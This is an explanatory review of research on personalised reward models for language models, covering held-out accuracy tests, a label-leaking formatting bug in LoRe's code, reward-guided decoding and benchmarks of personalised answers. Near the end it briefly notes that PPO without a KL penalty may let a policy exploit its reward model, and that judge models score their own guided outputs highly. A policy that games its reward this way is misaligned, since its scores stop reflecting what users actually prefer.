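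The ±0.19 measures variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of pairs. If the versions with and without deviations ranked 5% of the 9,010 held-out pairs differently, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.05/9010), or 0.24 percentage points. The test could therefore have missed a true gain of up to about half a point.

A strong penalty could have suppressed useful deviations, so the researchers tried nine penalty strengths. The deviations made no clear difference at any strength, including zero (−0.12 ± 0.24 points). They also didn't help the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

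A third check used new users. The researchers fitted the shared rewards and the population term to 140 people, then kept both fixed and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60. The base model scored 63.8% on these 60.

| Pairs from each new user | Population term only | With a fitted deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
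| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The population term worked as well for people outside the training data as for people in it, and adapting the term to these new people never helped. Each choice yields three pairs, so 50 pairs can come from as few as 17 choices.

On PRISM, the population term raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%. Scoring people's held-out pairs with their own weights was no better than using the weights of another person chosen at random.

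The population term seems to capture something that annotators within a dataset share. When the researchers fitted RBD separately to two halves of a larger group of 941 Community Alignment annotators, the first half's population term predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own term did (67.0% against 67.2%). But the term transferred poorly between datasets. When fitted to PRISM, it scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the base model's 63.6% in that comparison. So part of what the annotators share may be a reaction to the particular responses in their dataset.

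### Could the method have found personal preferences?

If the deviations don't help, either people's tastes differ little or the method cannot detect the differences. Eldagla and colleagues ran two positive controls, which test the second possibility by adding a known difference to the data and checking whether the method finds it.

For the first, they simulated 60 users who each liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. All the users judged responses from the same pool of 1,200, with an average of 240 pairs each, close to the median in Community Alignment. On 37% of the distinct pairs, different users preferred different responses. The table gives accuracy on one split of the data:

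| Reward used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 48% |
| One reward fitted to everyone | 52% |
| Another user's fitted reward | 58% |
| The user's own fitted reward | 91% |
| The user's true reward | 100% |

A user's own reward beat another user's by 40 percentage points, averaged over four seeds. But the method often confused similar users. About half of the fitted rewards were closer to another user's true reward than to that of the user they were fitted to.

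The second control used PRISM's real responses. The researchers divided the participants into two groups and altered the features so that one group's chosen responses always pointed along one direction in the feature space and the other group's always pointed the opposite way. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the added preference to 83% with it. In a separate comparison on the altered data, users' own rewards scored 88% and a global reward scored 57%.

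### What the controls leave open

These controls rule out a fault that would stop RBD from finding any personal preferences. They also show that 15 pairs per person can be enough when two groups want opposite things, but most real differences are probably much weaker.

The weakest preference the researchers added to PRISM was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' features. If those differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, their typical size along any one direction would be 1/√4096, or 1/64, of their length, so the added preference would be 32 times as large as the natural variation along its direction. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so the ratio may be lower, but the control still provides little evidence about subtle tastes.

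The simulated users were also easier to model than people. They always chose according to their true reward, and the researchers left out pairs that a user valued almost equally. Real annotators often contradict themselves, especially on close pairs.

RBD may also be unable to represent some preferences. Its rewards are linear in the features, so it can miss, for example, a preference for a medium amount of detail, which PAL's ideal points can represent. Eldagla and colleagues also produced the features with only one reward model, trained on pooled preferences. That training may have removed information about qualities that some people like and others dislike.

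*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this last possibility seriously. Their method has the same weighted-sum structure, but they trained the language model together with the users' weights. With ten choices from each new user, it predicted 70.5% of that user's other choices, compared with 62.6% for a global reward model. When they instead trained the language model without user identifiers and refitted only its last layer for each person, accuracy was 62.9%. The features learned from pooled choices may not have captured the differences between users. However, the last layer had 1,024 weights per user, compared with 32 in the main method, so ten choices may have been too few to fit them.

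Despite its title, this study used simulated users rather than real people. Each user liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length and its proportion of adverbs. In a second experiment, existing reward models served as the users, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. Both experiments are closer to positive controls than to evidence about how much real annotators differ. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because each existing reward model averages over many people's tastes. The results on Community Alignment do not support that prediction, but they are an imperfect test of it because the language model was kept fixed.

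### How formatting gave away the answer

LoRe had appeared to show large personal differences on PRISM, where it beat a global model by 8.5 points. But its released code stored chosen responses as text and rejected ones as lists, so the language model received rejected answers inside square brackets and quotation marks, and chosen answers as plain text. The test pairs had the same flaw, so testing on held-out data did not expose it.

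Eldagla and colleagues reran the code with both responses stored as text. Held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 turns because those turns had no rejected response, and the original code had used an empty pair of brackets in its place. They then fixed a second error. The code was supposed to keep LoRe's shared rewards close to the base model's scoring layer, but it loaded part of a different layer.

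LoRe's developers told them that the formatting flaw had affected the published results. How it produced a lead over the global model is less clear, since a global model could have learned to spot the brackets too. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another per-user method, also reran both models:

| Dataset | Published: global model | Published: LoRe | Rerun: global model | Rerun: LoRe |
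|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 64.4% | 63.0% |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per training user | 60.0% | 65.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 pairs per training user | 63.7% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 68.6% |

On PRISM, LoRe's accuracy fell and its lead disappeared. On TL;DR, both models improved, but the global model improved more, which reduced LoRe's lead to half a point. Raj's global reward model, fine-tuned on PRISM, reached 64.0% on people outside its training data, which also suggests that the published 71.0% was too high.

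Very high accuracy can be a sign of a problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their own choices, so a model that predicts 98% of them is probably relying on something other than their preferences. Reading a few pairs exactly as the language model receives them would have revealed the brackets.

A more systematic check is to pick the "chosen" response at random in the raw data and then rerun everything, including the formatting. Accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays high, the processing is leaking the label. The check has to start from the raw data because randomising the labels after the text has been converted to features would bring accuracy down to 50% even if the processing leaked the label.

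### How many pairs and how many people

Even a correct pipeline can produce misleading results for individuals. An accuracy of p measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a typical PRISM participant, with 15 held-out pairs and an accuracy near 60%, this formula gives the standard error of 13 percentage points mentioned earlier. For the median annotator in the Community Alignment test, with about 45 held-out pairs, it gives 7 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take nearly 400 pairs. The true standard errors are larger because pairs from the same turn share responses.

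Errors of this size can make some users look especially hard to model. *One Adapts to Any* introduces a training objective that gives these users more weight, and measures accuracy on the people for whom the model did worst. Suppose instead that the model were equally accurate for everyone, at 65%, and that each person's test data were worth ten independent pairs. Chance alone would then produce very similar figures:

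| New PRISM users | Reported accuracy | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 53% |

This match shows that an accuracy below 50% for the worst tenth of users is poor evidence that their tastes are unusual. It does not prove that all users are equally predictable, because the effective number of test pairs is a guess.

Averaging over many people solves part of the problem. If true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of b, the average over m people with n pairs each has a standard error of

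√((b² + p(1 − p)/n) / m)

With b at 5 points, PRISM's 1,029 people and 15 pairs each give a standard error of 0.4 points. The TL;DR tests have about 1,875 pairs from each of 40 workers, nearly five times as many in total, yet their standard error is 0.8 points. More pairs per worker would barely reduce it, because the remaining error comes from having only 40 workers. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound with the same structure for the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its expected loss across the whole population. (Comparisons between two models on the same people are more precise, since some of the differences between people cancel out.)

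Published margins of error do not always reflect this. *EXACT* tested separate reward models for individual PRISM users and reported standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.0 points across samples of ten people. Chance alone should produce a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

### Gains found with real annotators

Some studies have nevertheless reported gains on real people's choices. In the table, the global model for RBD is RBD's fitted model without its deviations, and the other global models are separate Bradley-Terry reward models. The figures for written personas and P-GenRM are for models with 70 billion parameters.

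| Method and dataset | Global model | With personal information |
|---|---|---|
| RBD, Community Alignment | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Meta-learned weights, PRISM | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Meta-learned weights, TL;DR with 150 pairs | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Written personas, filtered PRISM | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| Written personas, filtered Chatbot Arena | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| P-GenRM, filtered PRISM | 63.4% | 66.2% |
| P-GenRM, filtered Chatbot Arena | 71.1% | 73.4% |

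The meta-learned weights come from *One Adapts to Any*, which trains starting weights to work well after one small training step on a new user's choices. Its highest PRISM result, 65.3%, used features from a newer Skywork model, so the table shows its result with the older features that the baselines appear to share.

The gains of 0.5 to 1.2 points may not come from personalisation. The experiments don't test the starting weights without the user's training step, the equivalent of removing RBD's deviations. The step may also be very small. On PRISM, the learning rate was 0.001 with Adam, an optimiser whose first step typically changes each weight by about the learning rate. Unless the starting weights were tiny, one such step would hardly change a user's reward. However, accuracy on new users rose as they supplied more examples, which is evidence for a personal effect.

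Ryan and colleagues had a language model infer a written persona from each user's choices and added the persona to the reward model's input. The improvements of 0.5 and 0.7 points were well within the 95% intervals, and the personas lowered accuracy on PRISM with an 8-billion-parameter model. VPL and PAL again did worse than the global model, but the global model had the advantage of being trained on the unfiltered dataset.

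The same experiments contain better evidence that a user's past choices carry some information about that user. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on filtered PRISM rose from 54.4% to 57.8% without fine-tuning when its prompt included examples of the user's earlier choices, but adding the user's demographics did not help. The personas also described individuals slightly better than chance. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched what a participant had written about their ideal AI model, it found a strong match for 56% of personas paired with the right participant and about 47% of those paired with a random one.

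*P-GenRM* has the strongest result on PRISM, with a lead of 2.8 points and a standard error of about 1.1. On Chatbot Arena, its lead over the global model shrank from 5.5 points with 8 billion parameters to 2.3 with 70 billion, which is within the margin of error.

Several differences could explain why P-GenRM gained from personal information and RBD did not. P-GenRM takes a user's past choices as text and can interpret them differently for different prompts, while RBD represents each person with a few fixed weights. The benchmark keeps only prompts that leave room for taste, which probably raises the share of pairs on which people differ, and so the most that personalisation can add. P-GenRM's written reasoning may also account for part of its lead.

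Fitting RBD to the filtered PRISM pairs would show how much the filter matters. Running P-GenRM on Community Alignment, once with each person's own history and once with someone else's, would test whether a more flexible method finds preferences that RBD missed. Zhang and colleagues recommend Community Alignment for such work because its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

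In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 28 volunteers judged new answers adapted to them and preferred these answers 67% of the time, plus or minus about 10 points. If that margin reflects variation between volunteers, their individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 26 points, twice what chance would produce with 15 comparisons each. So some volunteers probably liked the adapted answers much more than others did. The shared rewards used to produce those answers came entirely from simulated users.

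## Does a more accurate reward model give better responses?

Most tests of per-user reward models measure how well a model ranks existing responses. A model that does this well may still be poor at guiding a chatbot as it writes new ones. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether more accurate reward models lead to text closer to what the user would have written. They found almost no connection, although this is probably partly because of how they used the rewards.

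### Steering a response token by token

Training a separate policy for every user with reinforcement learning would be too expensive for a large service. Rezk and colleagues therefore studied reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy's weights alone and changes how it picks each token (a word or part of a word). At every step, the algorithm takes the policy's most probable next tokens and gives each one the score

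ln(probability of the token) + λ × reward

where the reward comes from the user's reward model. It keeps the token with the highest score, and λ sets how strongly the reward counts.

Suppose a policy is writing a title for someone who likes plain wording. It gives "Towards" a probability of 0.6 and "Learning" a probability of 0.3, and their rewards are 0.2 and 1.0. With λ = 1, the scores are −0.31 and −0.20, so the title starts with "Learning". With λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.41 and −0.70, so it starts with "Towards".

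This requires a reward for an unfinished response. An ordinary reward model learns from complete responses, so its score for half a sentence may mean very little. Two of the global baselines are designed to avoid this problem. One averages its scores over all the tokens in a response, and the other, GenARM, learns a separate reward for each token.

### Policy accuracy

To measure whether guidance points in the right direction, Rezk and colleagues calculate the decoding score for both responses in a held-out pair:

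sum over tokens of [ln(probability) + λ × reward]

Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response the user chose gets the higher total. It differs from reward-model accuracy because the total includes the policy's own probabilities and the rewards for unfinished text. Neither measure involves generating new responses.

On TL;DR, the two measures often disagreed. These are the results for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters:

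| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM (global) | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Policy without a reward | – | 64.6% |

Rezk and colleagues summarise the link with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both measures rank the methods identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across three policy sizes on TL;DR, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, which means that 54 to 66% of pairs of methods were in the same order on both measures. On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. But only eight methods have both measures on each dataset, so τ would have a standard error of about 0.29 even if the rankings were unrelated. These results therefore cannot rule out a moderate link.

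The comparison with the unguided policy is also uneven, because the unguided score is the average log-probability per token while the guided score is a total. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token summary totals −13.9 and a 40-token summary −27.7, although their averages are equal. The total therefore favours short responses even when the reward is zero, so a method can fall below the unguided policy without having learned a harmful reward.

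### LoRe's success on TL;DR

LoRe clearly beat every other method in policy accuracy on TL;DR. The formatting flaw that inflated its published PRISM results probably didn't affect this result. Bose and colleagues' code prepares the two datasets with separate scripts, and neither Eldagla and colleagues nor Rezk and colleagues report the flaw in the TL;DR data. Rezk and colleagues also wrote their own version of LoRe, and the global model's accuracy of 73.7% shows no sign of a leak.

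But the preferences were probably simulated. Rezk and colleagues describe them as binary and stylistic, and they used ten training users and 31 new ones, the same numbers as in PAL's summarisation test. In that test, each simulated user either always preferred the longer summary or always preferred the shorter one. If the labels are the same, two shared rewards are enough to describe every user, and Rezk and colleagues gave LoRe two. A total over tokens also depends directly on length. The result shows that a per-user reward can guide decoding when the preference is this simple.

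### PRISM's two sets of accuracies

On PRISM's real choices, no per-user reward model was more accurate than the global one. The table includes two versions of LoRe, one that trains the shared rewards and the users' weights together and one that alternates between them. It gives policy accuracy for policies with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward model, one pair per user | Reward model, full test set | Policy, 0.5B | Policy, 7B |
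|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Global, averaged over tokens | 62.1% | 59.2% | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% | – | – |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe, alternating | 67.2% | 60.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| LoRe, together | 66.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Separate networks, averaged | 60.4% | 49.1% | 57.6% | 56.4% |
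| Separate networks | 52.8% | 49.7% | 59.5% | 58.0% |

The paper's tables report reward-model accuracies of 52.8% to 74.3%, compared with 77.9% for the global model, but its discussion presents these figures as policy accuracy.

Measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of computation, so Rezk and colleagues measured it on one pair from each of 139 new users and reported reward-model accuracy on the same pairs. With so few pairs, an accuracy of 77.9% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The global model scored 13 points lower on the full test set than on these pairs, a larger drop than chance would normally produce, so the selected pairs were probably easier than average. The full test set gives a better estimate of reward-model accuracy, and on it the global model led PReF by only 1.8 points.

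VPL had the highest policy accuracy with the two smaller policies, although its reward-model accuracy was 9.5 points below the global model's. Rezk and colleagues call this a complete reversal of the ranking. But VPL led by at most 1.9 points on 139 pairs, and it was slightly behind with the two larger policies.

The global model's policy accuracy was the same at all four policy sizes. Rezk and colleagues chose the λ that maximised policy accuracy on training users, and it may have been so large that the policy's own probabilities hardly mattered. Guidance that strong could produce poor text, but they did not evaluate generated text on PRISM.

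### Comparing output with titles that researchers wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. To evaluate new text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from a dataset of researchers' abstracts and titles. A reward model learns from pairs of titles in which the chosen title is the researcher's own and the rejected one belongs to a paper with a similar abstract. The policy then writes a title for a new abstract, and the evaluation compares that title with the researcher's real one. Pref-LaMP has 485 training users and 126 new ones, with about 49 pairs each.

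The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Suppose the researcher wrote "Learning from noisy votes" and the policy wrote "Robust preference models from noisy votes". The titles have four and six words and share three, so the usual version of the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6, or 60 on a scale of 100.

The table shows results for a policy with 7 billion parameters. In the last column, each reward model compares the title generated with its guidance to the policy's ordinary title.

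| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Reward model prefers its own title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | – | 45.5 | – |
| Global | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Global, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| GenARM (global) | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| LoRe, together | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, alternating | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
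| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 47.4 | – |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 | – |

The best reward-guided methods improved on the ordinary policy by half a point. Adding the user's own past examples to the prompt worked much better, especially when the algorithm retrieved examples relevant to the new abstract. Larger policies benefited more from retrieved examples, which lowered ROUGE-1 slightly with 0.5 billion parameters (from 40.3 to 40.0) but raised it by 2.0 points with 3 billion and 3.4 with 7 billion.

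None of the ranking-based measures (reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy and the self-judged win rate) predicted ROUGE-1. At each policy size, their Kendall's τ with ROUGE-1 was between −0.19 and −0.02.

The global model, the joint version of LoRe and the averaged per-user networks had reward-model accuracies of 85%, 66% and 67%, yet their ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.05 points of one another at every policy size. The most likely reason is that the rewards rarely changed which token came next. For this dataset, Rezk and colleagues chose λ to balance ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy, which could favour weak guidance. If the rewards had almost no influence, the experiment cannot show whether a more accurate reward model would have improved the responses.

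The low scores for VPL and the alternating version of LoRe are also misleading. Their standard deviations across training runs were 14.2 and 8.4 points. If there were three runs, these figures are consistent with two ordinary runs scoring about 46 and one that collapsed. A collapsed run is a risk for a developer, but it does not show that accurate rewards usually produce bad titles. The global model that averages over tokens is a clearer failure, because it had the highest policy accuracy but its titles scored well below the ordinary policy's at every size.

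Pref-LaMP may also contain little personal preference to learn. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often reject it because it does not fit the abstract, without using the author's style at all. That would explain why a global model reached 85%. Past examples may help by showing what titles in the author's field look like. Testing with examples from another researcher in the same field would help show whether the benefit comes from the field or from the author's personal style.

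### Reward models that judge their own output

Rezk and colleagues use the last column of the table to criticise the common practice of evaluating responses with the reward model that guided them. GenARM scored its own titles higher in 99.8 to 100% of cases, but their ROUGE-1 score was half a point above the ordinary policy's with the smallest policy and 0.3 points below it with the largest.

This design almost guarantees high win rates. Suppose a reward model gives every response a random number. Best-of-n sampling with n = 16 would still pick a response that the same model scores above a fresh one 94% of the time, because the highest of 17 random numbers is usually among the 16. A high win rate therefore shows that the search found a high score, even if the score doesn't reflect what people prefer. Pairwise accuracy on held-out choices avoids this problem because people made those choices,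 and so does a comparison with the user's real text.

ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so it can give a low score to a title that is as good as the original, or one that the researcher might even prefer. BERTScore, which compares meaning using a language model's internal representations, also ranked retrieved examples first (72.2, against 70.8 for the best reward-guided methods). Both scores measure similarity to the original title, not whether the researcher would have been satisfied with the generated one.

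### Small reward models and rebuilt methods

The reward models in these experiments had 135 million parameters on TL;DR and 0.5 billion on the other datasets, while the policies had up to 7 billion. When the prompt contains a user's past titles, the full policy processes them. In the reward-guided methods, the reward model had to learn the user's preferences, with less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest policy. Putting examples in the prompt may therefore have worked better at 7 billion parameters partly because a larger model processed them.

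Rezk and colleagues also changed some of the methods. They tested LoRe without the strong existing reward model used in its published PRISM experiments and without the penalty for moving away from that model. They changed how PReF sets its starting values so that it could score single responses, and PRISM lacks the overlapping judgements that PReF needs. These results therefore test the general approach more than the published systems.

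The most important restriction is that Rezk and colleagues applied rewards during decoding, which requires scoring unfinished text. Ordinary reward models learn to score complete responses, so best-of-n sampling would suit them better, but Rezk and colleagues rejected it because generating many responses takes too long. GenARM avoids the problem of unfinished text and did no better, which they take as a sign of a deeper obstacle. But GenARM was a global model here, so its result does not show how a per-user reward designed for decoding would perform.

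### Best-of-n and PPO with six reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Its benchmark, which is separate from Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench, contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Every question comes with a list of points the user wanted addressed, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them.

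The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, also from Gemini 3 Flash. With the user's list of points in the prompt, the model reached 98 to 99%. The reward models in the main test received no information about the user, so the gap doesn't straightforwardly measure failure at personalisation. A model can beat 50% without that information because some of the lists overlap with what most people want.

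Ma and colleagues' human ratings do not fully support their conclusion that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user. On a five-point scale, the chosen answers averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, while the rejected answers averaged 4.3 to 4.7. Simple classifiers that used only common function words, or features such as length and punctuation, also picked the chosen answer 61 to 65% of the time.

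In the test of new responses, six reward models each guided a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 32B scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the user's points. The accuracies below are averages over the three subject areas.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
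| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best answers under both best-of-n sampling and PPO, but the least accurate one came a close second. Spearman's correlation between the accuracy and score rankings was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

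Six reward models are too few to support that conclusion. If there were no relationship, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.45. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise the two correlations to 0.7 and 0.9, so one model largely determines the result. The narrow confidence intervals that Ma and colleagues offer in response to this concern cover the error in each model's accuracy from testing on about 1,000 pairs, not the error from comparing only six models.

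In best-of-n sampling, every reward model improved the answers, including the one that ranked only 54% of pairs correctly. PPO training with two of the reward models made the policy worse. Ma and colleagues trained with no KL penalty, so the PPO results may depend more on how easily a policy can exploit each reward model than on how well the model ranks ordinary answers.

### What people think of personalised answers

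Qwen's scores in that experiment closely matched human ratings of the benchmark's answers, but those answers were written to differ as much as possible on the user's points. Judges agree with people much less on more natural personalised answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used facts about users that language models had extracted from real conversations. Three crowdworkers selected the facts relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then wrote a generic answer and one that used these facts, and the same crowdworkers compared them on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference.

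The crowdworkers rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, a slight preference for personalisation. The language models acting as judges gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 to 4.02, and the correlations between their ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.38.

Several of the open-weight judges rewarded superficial personalisation, giving higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The crowdworkers were indifferent to such phrases. Models that used them more often in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across the five models. An evaluation can therefore be partly circular if the judge shares habits with the model that wrote the answer, even when the judge did not guide that answer.

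Zhang, Liu and August also trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The crowdworkers' ratings had a correlation of just 0.33 with each other. Averaging three ratings removes some of the noise, so a perfect model of the crowdworkers' shared opinion could reach a correlation of roughly 0.77 with the average. Disagreement between raters therefore explains only part of the poor result. The small size of the dataset, only 1,101 ratings, may explain more.

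The crowdworkers were also judging on behalf of someone else, so they could tell whether an answer used a fact sensibly, but not whether the user would have liked it. The volunteers who tested PReF judged answers adapted to themselves and usually preferred them, but that test also used different methods and prompts.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Personalising a reward model may damage its other abilities, even when it improves predictions of a user's choices. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on three datasets. Two of them, PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, have simulated users. Those in P-SOUPS have opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style, so they disagree on nearly every pair of responses. The third, TL;DR, was labelled by real workers, and the researchers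 used the five who gave the most labels.

They compared one reward model for everyone, a separate one for each user, and a shared one that receives the user's identifier with the prompt. The table shows RewardBench accuracy after fine-tuning, with the safety score first and the reasoning score second. The original reward model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning.

| Fine-tuning data | One for everyone | Separate for each user | Shared, with identifier |
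|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 83% / 75% | 88% / 83% | 83% / 75% |
| TL;DR | 87% / 83% | 93% / 84% | 93% / 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 70% / 58% | 82% / 77% | 70% / 54% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax" and warn of declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. But the reward model for everyone lost more than the separate ones on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, the separate models lost 10 points in safety and the model for everyone lost 22. The version with identifiers lost as much in safety as the model for everyone, but it had not learned to personalise, since it predicted only 50% of users' choices.

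The losses therefore seem to come from fine-tuning on this kind of data rather than from fitting individuals. Contradictory labels may be especially damaging, and fitting each user separately removes the contradictions. Separate fitting also helped the one PersonalLLM user who usually disagreed with the majority. The shared reward model predicted 35% of that user's choices, while the user's own model predicted 71%. These separate models had far more data than a real user could supply, with up to 100,000 comparisons in some experiments.

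On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people's choices, the separate models did no worse than the original reward model on safety or reasoning, but they predicted those choices no better. Dong and colleagues measured how reward models rank fixed pairs of answers and did not train policies. A reward model that more often ranks unsafe answers above safe ones could lead a policy to write more unsafe answers, but these experiments do not show how often that would happen.
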